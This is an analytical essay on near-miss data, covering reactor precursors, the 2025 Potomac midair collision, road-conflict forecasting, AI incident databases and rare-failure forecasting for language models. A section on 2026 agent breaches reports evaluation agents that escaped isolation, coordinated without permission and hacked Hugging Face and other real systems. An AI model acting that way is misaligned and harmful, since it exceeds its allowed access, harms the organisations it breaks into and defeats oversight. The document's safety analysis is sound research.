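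Outside reviewers commented on the study, but Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) worked for Science Applications, the same company as Minarick and Kukielka, so their *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* was less independent than its title suggests. Minutes of an NRC advisory committee from February 1983 record plans to respond to reviewers by using more data from individual plants and testing how sensitive the results were to the assumptions. The follow-up for 1980–1981, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, estimated a lower frequency than for the 1970s, although some of the decreases behind that estimate were not statistically significant.

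### Weaknesses of the method

The scores depend on the same kind of model that engineers use to predict accidents, so they are only partly an independent check on those predictions. In the simplified plant, assuming that one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both generators, such as contaminated fuel, raises the calculated chance of core damage after the same loss of power from 4.5 to about 19 in a million. The programme improves the models over time, because analysts compare each model with what happened and correct it where the two disagree. Fields that have no such model can only count their near misses, because scoring them requires one.

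Adding up the scores can also count the same risk more than once. Suppose an initiating event happens once per 100 reactor-years, and the only safety system that can respond is broken 1% of the time. In 10,000 reactor-years there will be about 100 initiating events, each with a 1% chance of finding the system broken, which adds up to one expected accident. The system will also be broken for a total of 100 reactor-years, each with a 1% chance of an initiating event, which adds up to the same expected accident. Adding all the scores therefore gives two expected accidents instead of one. Counting the accident itself as 1 if it happens, as the study of the 1970s did, would raise the total to three.

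The NRC avoids some of this double counting. If a shutdown occurs while equipment is broken, analysts calculate both kinds of score and keep the higher one. This does not help when the initiating event and the broken equipment occur separately. An accident that needs four failures could be counted about four times, or five if the accident also happens. Double counting could explain part of the gap between the study and the industry, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 30.

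The most serious weakness of precursor analysis is that it can miss accidents nobody has modelled. An event gets a score only if someone notices it and analysts recognise how it could lead to an accident. An NRC summary of WASH-1400 raised this problem in the 1970s, in a section on how anyone could know that the study covered every accident. In 2002 leaks at Davis-Besse were found to have corroded the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and the NRC scored the plant's combined defects at 6 in 1,000. The damage had built up for years without adding anything to the precursor record.

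All of the NRC's models have included earthquakes since December 2017 and high winds since 2020. Most still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, even though the event with the highest score on the NRC's list was a fire. When analysts assess a fault at a plant whose model omits these hazards, they have to use other documents, some from the mid-1990s, to judge the additional risk.

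## Near-miss data in aviation and road traffic

Aviation and road safety analysts mostly measure near misses by how close two vehicles came to each other. This is simpler than scoring a near miss at a reactor, which requires a detailed model of the plant. Analysts can collect thousands of vehicle near misses at one airport or junction, but still have to work out how many occur for each collision.

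### How aviation collects near misses

In the United States, some near-miss data in aviation come from reports by pilots, air traffic controllers and airline staff. Airline staff and controllers can report safety problems voluntarily, and accepted reports cannot be used to discipline them. NASA has run a separate confidential reporting scheme since 1976. Controllers must report some events, such as aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also asks pilots to report near midair collisions, which it defines as passing within 500 feet of another aircraft or any encounter that a crew member considers a collision hazard.

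The rest of the data comes from instruments. The collision-avoidance system on large airliners gives pilots traffic advisories, which warn that another aircraft is close, and resolution advisories, which tell them to climb, descend or level off. Flight recorders store nearly all the resolution advisories but fewer than half of the traffic advisories. An FAA system called ARIA scans radar tracks and calculates a risk index for each encounter from the aircraft's distance apart and closing speed. It sends the riskiest encounters to staff for review.

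The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme combines many of these sources. Airlines contribute reports and flight data, and a contractor removes identifying details before analysing the material. The programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024.

### From close encounters to collision risk

Collision-risk models use this kind of data to estimate the probability of a collision. The best known dates from the 1960s, when Peter Reich of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment studied how far apart airliners crossing the Atlantic needed to be. His model combines how often aircraft on neighbouring tracks pass each other with the chance that they have strayed far enough to overlap. Large deviations are too rare to measure directly, so analysts fit a curve to the small ones and extrapolate.

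Other models replay encounters on a computer and vary the details. Investigators of the 2025 collision described below simulated it with different equipment. Resolution advisories are normally switched off close to the ground to avoid false alarms. When a newer version of the airliner's system could give them down to 300 feet, the simulated risk of a near midair collision fell by more than 90%. Such a model can compare two warning systems fairly well even if its estimate of the absolute risk is wrong, because the same error affects both.

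### The collision near Reagan airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

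The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was descending across the river towards runway 33. They collided at 278 feet. Even a helicopter flying at exactly 200 feet over the shoreline would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach.

The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), draws on many systems for its counts of close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

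| Source | Period | Events | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
| Radar: within 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 210 | 5.4 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
| Traffic advisories caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 5,328 | 111 |
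| Resolution advisories caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 78 | 1.6 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 0.7 |
| Confidential reports to NASA | 1988–2024 | 33 | under 0.1 |
| US Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |

The two 85s are a coincidence. According to the radar figure, about one in 11,000 commercial takeoffs and landings involved a very close encounter. Some events in the table probably appear in more than one row, because a pilot might report an encounter that also triggered an alert.

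There is no standard definition of a close encounter, so nobody can tell from these figures whether Reagan was unusually dangerous. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, says that the first estimates investigators received conflicted with later ones. The board has since recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition and publish a database of close encounters.

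The Army's lack of near-miss reports reflects its reporting practices more than the safety of its flying. Military aircraft made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes within five nautical miles of the airport in the 13 months to January 2025. Yet the Army's near-miss system held only 24 reports from October 2019 to February 2025, none from near the airport. The Army encouraged its pilots to report near misses but did not require it. In the year before the collision, pilots in the brigade that operated the helicopter filed no hazard reports of any kind.

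One measure was reassuring. Flights near Reagan had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of the 257 tracked. But this measure did not cover the part of the approach where the collision happened, because an airliner's system stops giving these advisories once the plane descends below 900 feet.

### What the counts could have shown

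A count of encounters alone does not show how likely a collision is. By the usual rule for records without a disaster, 15,214 encounters with no collision are compatible with a risk as high as 1 in about 5,000 per encounter. At 390 encounters a month, that would mean a collision every 13 months. Applying the same rule to the 39 months without a collision gives the same limit, with no need to count encounters.

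A separate FAA radar analysis of helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 from January 2018 to February 2025 found 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, of which 348, or about a twelfth, were within 500 feet. The share would be about a quarter if aircraft passed each other at random, so pilots and controllers were presumably keeping them apart.

These two counts allow a rough forecast. The board's monthly averages imply that the analysis covered 62 months. If aircraft collide when they pass within 50 feet, and encounters keep getting rarer at the same rate down to that distance, the expected number of collisions is about 0.1 in 62 months, or roughly one in 50 years. If avoidance stopped working within 500 feet, so that aircraft passed at random there, the forecast would be one collision every 18 months. That would have meant about eight collisions since 2013, so the estimate of one in 50 years is more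 plausible.

Even one collision in 50 years would be a very high risk by airline standards. The airport handles about 290,000 commercial takeoffs and landings a year, so that rate is about one collision per 15 million. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* reports that a passenger's risk of dying in any kind of crash was 1 in 13.7 million per boarding worldwide in 2018–2022. Two helicopter routes at one airport would therefore have added about as much risk as all other causes of crashes combined.

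This forecast is crude because two counts cannot show whether the curve keeps its shape at shorter distances. But the FAA has already collected the radar data needed to make it.

The radar tracks also showed that about half of the 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 in the 13 months to January 2025 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Together with the 75-foot gap on the charts, this meant that the route could not keep helicopters and jets apart unless someone intervened.

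### Why nobody acted

The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of these sources but did not routinely add up the radar encounters. ARIA flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The board's chair, Homendy, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that these reviews were subjective and focused mostly on whether anyone had broken the rules. Helicopter pilots near the airport routinely told controllers that they could see an airplane and would keep clear of it themselves, and a close pass under that arrangement could be legal.

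Other organisations had even less information. The airline, PSA, had no access to the radar data on encounters. The Army did not take part in ASIAS. It also did not collect flight data from its helicopters to monitor safety, because the programme for doing so, which Pentagon policy required, had no funding. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had triggered alerts in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

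Some controllers in the airport's tower recognised the danger before the collision. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of them proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. Members recalled that the proposal was not adopted, and one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. In 2022 the group used ARIA reports to choose three "hotspots" to mark on the helicopter chart, including the site of the later collision. The FAA rejected the idea because the term "hotspot" applied to movements on the ground.

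Michigan Public's *'There's a serious safety issue,' investigators say following DCA midair collision* (2025) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked in March 2025, "How did the FAA not know?" The tower's proposals suggest that better data would not have been enough. Controllers had sought the removal of that stretch of Route 4 for more than a decade, and the FAA took it off its charts within seven weeks of the collision, so the change was feasible.

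As with the leaks at Texas City, the counts look like a clearer warning in hindsight, since other airports may have had as many encounters without a collision. That objection applies less to the geometry of the route, because anyone who compared the two flight paths could have found the 75-foot gap. The FAA could not produce any record of the annual route reviews that its own rules required.

### Do airlines with more incidents kill more passengers?

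The Washington case concerns one hazard at one place. A broader claim is that airlines with many minor incidents are more likely to have fatal crashes. This is the airline version of the safety triangle, which roughly held for American mines.

Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, measured the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. The risk on a US domestic jet flight was about 1 in 7 million, so someone who took one every day would on average fly for about 19,000 years before being killed. They also compared the mortality risk of major US airlines in the early and mid-1990s with their rates of non-fatal incidents and accidents. Airlines with more incidents did not have a higher mortality risk, and the correlations were weak and slightly negative for every class of non-fatal event they used.

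This result is too weak to show that airlines which report more are safer. It is often read that way, on the theory that those airlines notice and fix more problems. With about ten airlines, a correlation anywhere between −0.63 and 0.63 could easily arise by chance. Deaths are also a very noisy measure of an airline's safety. At a risk of 1 in 7 million, an airline that made 5 million flights would have, on average, fewer than one crash that killed everyone on board, so most of the difference between airlines' records would be luck. The study does undermine ranking airlines by incident count, since it gives no sign that the ranking predicts deaths.

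Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used data from 1990 to 2007 to study whether US airlines improved after near misses. They found that airlines learned from accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and from near misses in which the danger was obvious. They found no improvement after near misses without clear signs of danger.

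### How near misses make people less cautious

Experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggest a reason. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an uncrewed space mission. Depending on the version, the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. The lucky manager had made the same decisions as the one whose mission failed, but participants rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one.

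Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found a similar effect with hurricanes. People who read that a house had escaped damage in earlier storms by chance were less willing to buy flood insurance or evacuate. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), the same researchers found that people took more risks when a near miss was described as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer when it was described as a disaster that almost happened.

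These choices were mostly hypothetical, so they do not show how much a professional pilot's behaviour changes. Each safe outcome is also slight evidence that the risk is low, so it is reasonable to learn something from it. But it is a mistake to treat a few escapes as strong evidence, or to ignore how close each one was.

One Army helicopter instructor had flown Route 4 near Reagan about 200 times and met traffic landing on runway 33 fewer than ten times. Controllers told him to wait each time, and he said a conflict there had "never even crossed his mind". His experience therefore taught him almost nothing about what would happen if a controller did not hold the helicopter back. The board concluded that relying on pilots to see and avoid airplanes had led both controllers and crews to drift into riskier habits.

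### Forecasting road crashes from near-collisions

Airliners collide too rarely for anyone to test forecasts based on near misses. Road junctions are better for this, because a busy one may have several crashes in a few years. Researchers at General Motors began counting traffic conflicts in the 1960s, and later studies replaced observers' judgements with measurements from video.

One such measurement is the post-encroachment time, the gap between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another arriving in it from a different direction. A gap of three seconds is usually harmless, half a second is alarming, and zero is a crash. Analysts can therefore use extreme value theory to estimate how often the gap would reach zero, by fitting a curve to the smallest gaps in each period or to all gaps below a threshold. This is easier than extrapolating losses or death tolls, because the analyst knows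 exactly which value marks a crash.

Suppose a camera records 100 gaps shorter than three seconds each week. An analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to how far each gap falls short of three seconds and estimates a scale of half a second. A crash is a shortfall of the full three seconds, or six times the scale.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a short gap becomes a crash | Expected crashes per year |
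|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 1 in 4.6 million | 0.001 |
| −0.10 | 1 in 9,500 | 0.5 |
| −0.05 | 1 in 1,250 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 in 400 | 13 |

Three months of video would estimate the shape parameter only to within about 0.05 either way. The fitted scale would shift to offset part of any error in the shape, so the real uncertainty is smaller than the table suggests. If the best estimate of the shape were −0.10, the 95% interval would run from about 0.06 to 5 crashes a year. Four years of crash records at the same junction might contain two crashes, which would give an interval of 0.06 to 1.8 crashes a year. The video estimate is less precise, but it takes three months instead of four years and does not require any crashes to occur.

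Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) introduced the method in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*. They filmed a dozen junctions with traffic lights in Indiana for about a working day each and forecast the number of right-angle collisions without using any crash data. The forecasts were related to several years of police records, a result the researchers called promising, but they had wide margins of error. The researchers estimated from simulations that three to six weeks of filming would match the precision of four years of crash counts.

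Later studies support the method with some qualifications. Zheng, Ismail and Meng (2014) applied it to lane changes on freeways and found that using all gaps below a threshold gave better estimates than using only the smallest gap in each period. Zheng, Sayed and Essa (2019) studied rear-end crashes at junctions, and their estimates were nearer the recorded number when they combined two measures of closeness. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) wanted to use the method to test self-driving cars and found that the estimate depended heavily on the choice of measure. An analyst without crash records would not know which measure to trust.

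The forecasts also assume that crashes are just closer versions of near-collisions. This may be false if drivers in the near-collisions saw the other car and braked, while drivers in the crashes never saw it. Similarly, in the Washington collision, the airliner's crew noticed the helicopter only about one second before impact, and the helicopter's crew never realised a collision was coming. In most of the recorded encounters, a pilot or controller was probably keeping the aircraft apart, so the recorded distances are only indirect evidence about what happens when nobody is doing so.

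Most of these validations count crashes of any severity. Researchers fitted about 100 cars around Washington with cameras and sensors for a year and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Most of the crashes were too minor for anyone to call the police. Arun and colleagues (2021) tried to forecast severe crashes separately by adding the change in speed that a collision would cause. Their estimates broadly agreed with the records of a few Australian junctions. Speed and closeness can both be measured before anyone is hurt, so this is a more promising way to forecast deaths than counting near misses alone. The forecasts still cover only crashes between a few vehicles, which happen often enough at ordinary junctions for researchers to test the forecasts.

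## Records of AI incidents

Most public evidence about AI harm consists of news stories that volunteers, researchers or software have sorted into lists of incidents. Nobody has data on AI comparable to what road safety analysts get by filming a junction, where they can count every vehicle and measure how close vehicles come to each other.

### What the databases hold

The AI Incident Database relies on reports from the public and from experts, which editors group into incidents. An incident can be an alleged harm or a near-harm. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,499 reports covering 1,366 incidents in March 2026, about four per incident. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), and the database's *Large language model developers* page now includes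 Incident 1783.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger list, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which software compiles from the news. It held about 18,935 entries in November 2026. These include hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not, so the total is not a count of harms. Two hazards from 10 November are a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components.

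The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the AI Incident Database. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. According to the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model reads the reports and assigns ratings from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

### How many incidents are severe

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, the September 2026 study of these ratings, used the 1,498 incidents in the tracker on 10 June. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were rated 1 and ten (0.7%) were rated 5. The study does not report how many were rated 4, or what share of incidents was severe or catastrophic overall.

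It does give a score for each category, from which we can work out an upper limit on how many incidents have a rating of 4 or 5. The score is the area under a curve of cumulative ratings, which equals (2 × average rating + 1) / 12, so we can calculate the average rating from it. The average limits how many incidents can be rated 4 or 5 because each one adds at least three points more to the total than a negligible incident does.

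| Direct harm | Average rating | Highest possible share rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 1.65 | 22% |
| Civil rights | 1.40 | 13% |
| Privacy | 1.37 | 12% |
| Financial | 1.34 | 6% |
| Physical | 1.14 | 5% |
| Infrastructure | 1.01 | under 0.5% |

These limits assume that only a few incidents have a rating of 0, as the study's other figures imply. The true shares are probably much lower, because they could reach the limits only if almost every incident above negligible were severe or, for financial harm, if none had a rating of 3.

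The tracker also uses "catastrophic" for less severe harm than the expert survey, which set the threshold at $100 billion of damage. The ten AI incidents with this rating cannot each have caused that much damage, so either the tracker's threshold is far lower or some of its ratings are wrong.

### What the September 2026 study measured

The study measured how concentrated harm is by counting the incidents at each rating from 1 to 5, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm, and calculating how unequal the counts were. The usual method is to rank incidents by size and work out what share of the total harm the largest few caused, but that requires an amount of harm for each incident. By the study's measure, environmental harm was the most concentrated category, followed by infrastructure, property, physical harm and harm to democracy.

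Environmental harm scored 0.461 on the study's main index, just below the maximum of 0.462, which a category gets if all its incidents have the same rating. It scored this high because nearly every incident was rated negligible. Only one has a direct environmental rating above 1, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The score would have been just as high if nearly every incident had been rated catastrophic. Malicious content has the highest average rating for direct harm but the lowest score on the index.

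The researchers suggest that the score could help to set priorities, though they caution that a high score does not mean greater severity. It is a poor guide to priorities because it tends to be higher for the categories with the least recorded harm. The area-under-the-curve score depends only on the average rating, so using it means assuming that the steps between ratings are equal, although the researchers present it as a way to avoid that assumption.

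### Could the records support a tail estimate?

Nobody appears to have published a fitted severity tail for AI harm. The September study fits no distribution. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiled 487 public records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages. It recorded financial losses in bands but left them out of the analysis because too few records included a loss band.

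A rating from 1 to 5 is much cruder than a sum of money. Slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, show a similar five-step scale from an expert survey. On that scale, a loss between $1 million and $100 million scores 3, and so does any accident that kills between 1 and 99 people. An analyst who knew the limits of each band could still estimate a tail index from the number of incidents in each.

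If a rating of 2 starts at a loss of $10,000 and losses above that size follow a power law, the tail index can be estimated from the 332 incidents with direct financial ratings above 1, ten of which have the top rating of 5. The estimate depends on the loss at which the top rating starts and on how many smaller incidents the database missed.

| Loss at which a rating of 5 starts | Index if the record is complete | Index if it holds only 1% of incidents rated 2 to 4 |
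|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.76 | 1.75 |
| $10 million | 0.51 | 1.17 |
| $1 billion | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Depending on how many smaller incidents are missing from the records, the estimated distribution of harm could have anything from a finite mean to a tail heavier than that of wars. Plausibly, 99% of the smaller incidents are missing. Most people who lose $14,000 to a fake celebrity video, as one woman in Ontario did, never appear in the news, but a loss of $1 billion almost certainly would.

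The ratings are also unreliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents in all ten categories. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but the reviewers' agreement was low. The MIT team plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model, which could change an estimate that depends on ten top-rated incidents even if no new incidents occur.

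Editors' choices also affect how many incidents are recorded. The AI Incident Database added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated election videos there and then searched local coverage for earlier cases. Another new entry describes an arrest in 2021. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

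Even with a complete list of incidents, we would need to know how much people use AI to work out how often its use causes harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes how readily people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. For most types of AI harm, nobody publishes the amount of use. The paper treats incident databases as a lower limit on harm, which is sound, but a lower limit does not show how the harm is distributed.

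Trends in incident records can depend heavily on what counts as one event. As a test case, one study searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. It found two matching entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the 2025 cases must come from three entries that summarise many conversations, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Counting entries gives a sixfold rise between the two years, while counting cases gives a rise of at least 5,000-fold.

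Multiple reports of the same event also need to be merged. Kumar and colleagues removed 115 duplicates from 602 candidate records. For *RiskNet*, a dataset built from news in several languages, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) match reports by comparing details such as the people involved, the AI system and the date. They set aside articles without enough detail to match, which is sensible for counting events but tends to exclude harm that builds up slowly with no clear date.

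The largest events are often the hardest to classify. The third entry in the AI Incident Database concerns Boeing's 737 MAX airliners. Two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The tracker gives the entry a 4 for direct physical harm, but many engineers would not call the flight-control software AI. Because so few incidents killed hundreds of people, including or excluding one could considerably change the estimated tail for deaths.

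The process behind the incidents also changes from year to year. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, tools that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents, and the number of such incidents has risen sharply since 2022. The share of incidents that people caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by incapable or unreliable AI systems fell. A curve fitted to all years would therefore combine failures of older systems with recent fraud, and neither would help much in predicting harm from agents that can break into computers.

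### Agents that broke into real systems

In 2026 several AI agents got into computer systems without permission. The largest known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

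OpenAI described the episode in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The agents had been taking an evaluation of their hacking ability. About 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

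OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public. In August the company announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, some of them as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency (2026), a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The OECD monitor's November entries include an OpenAI agent's June breach of an Australian health department website, after which the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator.

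Public databases cover incidents before a system's release poorly. In the MIT tracker, these incidents never make up more than a few percent of a year's total. Breaches during testing usually become public only if the developer or the victim discloses them. Atherton also left several agent cases from the end of July for a later roundup because editors processed them after the cut-off.

These breaches resemble the precursors that nuclear regulators score. The agents at Hugging Face left their test environment, coordinated without permission and broke into another company's systems. An agent with a destructive goal might have to do all three. A severity scale that rates only the harm done would leave out most of this behavior.

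### What a conditional probability would require

Nobody appears to have estimated the chance that the Hugging Face breach, or any other AI incident, could have ended in a disaster.

Kumar and colleagues found that harm occurred in 81 of 336 cases (24%) in which an agent based on generative AI took the action, but they say this figure does not measure the risk of using an agent. The share depends mostly on how the cases became public. Across the whole registry, harm occurred in 179 of the 202 real-world attacks or spontaneous failures, but in only 5 of the 285 cases that came from research demonstrations or reports of vulnerabilities. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the 24% to 40%.

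An estimate like the nuclear programme's would start with a definition of the disaster as specific as core damage. AI has no agreed equivalent, and a breach that almost leads to one disaster, such as the theft of a powerful model, may be far from causing another, such as a power grid failure.

The analyst would then have to list the remaining steps and estimate the chance of each. Suppose that a breach like the one at Hugging Face would cause a disaster only if the agents could alter software that other companies download (1 in 10), if nobody noticed the change before it spread (1 in 5), and if the altered software then disabled an essential service (1 in 20). The chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000, just enough to make the NRC's list of the most serious precursors. But these numbers are invented, and if each were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the chance could be as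 high as 1 in 37 or as low as 1 in 27,000.

Better numbers would require evidence about the safeguards, most importantly whether they held. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Public databases usually lack potentially sensitive records, such as the reasoning an agent writes as it works. The registry of agent incidents has a field for whether a safeguard held, but Kumar and colleagues could not analyse it because too few sources mentioned it.

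Developers could obtain some of this evidence by replaying a breach, as investigators did with the helicopter collision in Washington. They could run the same evaluation many times against a copy of the target, remove one safeguard at a time, and record how far the agents got. This would work for the technical steps but would give less evidence about whether staff at another company would notice an intrusion in time.

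The number of agents makes the estimate even harder. If each of the 700 had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 7%. If they all followed the same plan, that chance could be as low as 1 in 10,000. Agents that use the same message board are unlikely to be independent, but they are not necessarily identical.

Turning such scores into a frequency would also require knowing how many evaluations and other tasks agents carried out without a breach. Developers are best placed to count these. One breach in a thousand comparable evaluations would have very different implications from one in ten million.

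The Hugging Face reports contain useful warnings even without a score, like the account of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. Hundreds of agents worked together when they should have had no contact, and the company running them did not identify them as the attackers until after the victim had gone public. Isolation and prompt detection both failed in July, and anyone who argues that either will stop a more dangerous agent has to explain those failures.

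## Experiments that forecast rare failures of language models

Researchers who test a language model before its release know exactly how many queries they sent, whereas nobody knows how much AI use produced the incidents in public databases. They can also repeat a query thousands of times and measure how often the model fails. Their main problem is that a typical evaluation has hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send widely used models billions a day.

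### A failure that testing would miss

Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply once in every 10 million uses, and its developer tests it with 5,000 queries. The chance of seeing even one dangerous reply in testing is 0.05%. Over a billion uses, the model would give about 100 dangerous replies.

| True failure rate | Chance that 5,000 tests show a failure | Expected failures in 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|
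| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.05% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0005% | 1 |

By the usual rule for records without a disaster, 5,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 5,000, a rate that would still allow 600,000 failures in a billion uses. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10 million would take 30 million tests without a failure. Developers therefore need a way to learn about rare failures from tests that produced none.

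### How the forecast works

Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a method for forecasting rare failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful reply once. The chance that a query produces a given kind of reply is its elicitation probability. Two queries that both got refusals in testing may have probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion of getting a harmful reply. Measuring these probabilities shows which query came closer to causing a failure, much as the gap between two vehicles at a road junction shows how close they came to colliding.

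The researchers measure this probability for, say, 1,000 queries and keep the ten highest values. A larger set of queries would probably contain a riskier one, and extreme value theory suggests how fast the highest value should grow. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the scores have an exponential tail. The highest score then rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger sets of queries.

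For example, suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the riskiest has 1 in 10,000. About one query in 100 is at least as risky as the tenth, and about one in 1,000 is as risky as the first. The base-10 logarithms of the two probabilities are −6 and −4, so sampling ten times as many queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest expected probability by a third. The forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third.

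| Number of queries | Logarithm of the highest probability | Highest probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

The same line gives the share of queries whose chance of a harmful reply is above a chosen level, such as 50%. It also gives the chance of at least one harmful reply if people send each query once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, it is about 63%.

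### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, they had a Claude model without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries asking for instructions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or for up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one harmful reply. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a lognormal distribution to all the sampled queries instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

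| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Lognormal fitted to all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen level | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The lognormal did worse because it was fitted mostly to ordinary queries. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. This is good experimental evidence that estimating a distribution's tail from its body can give wrong answers.

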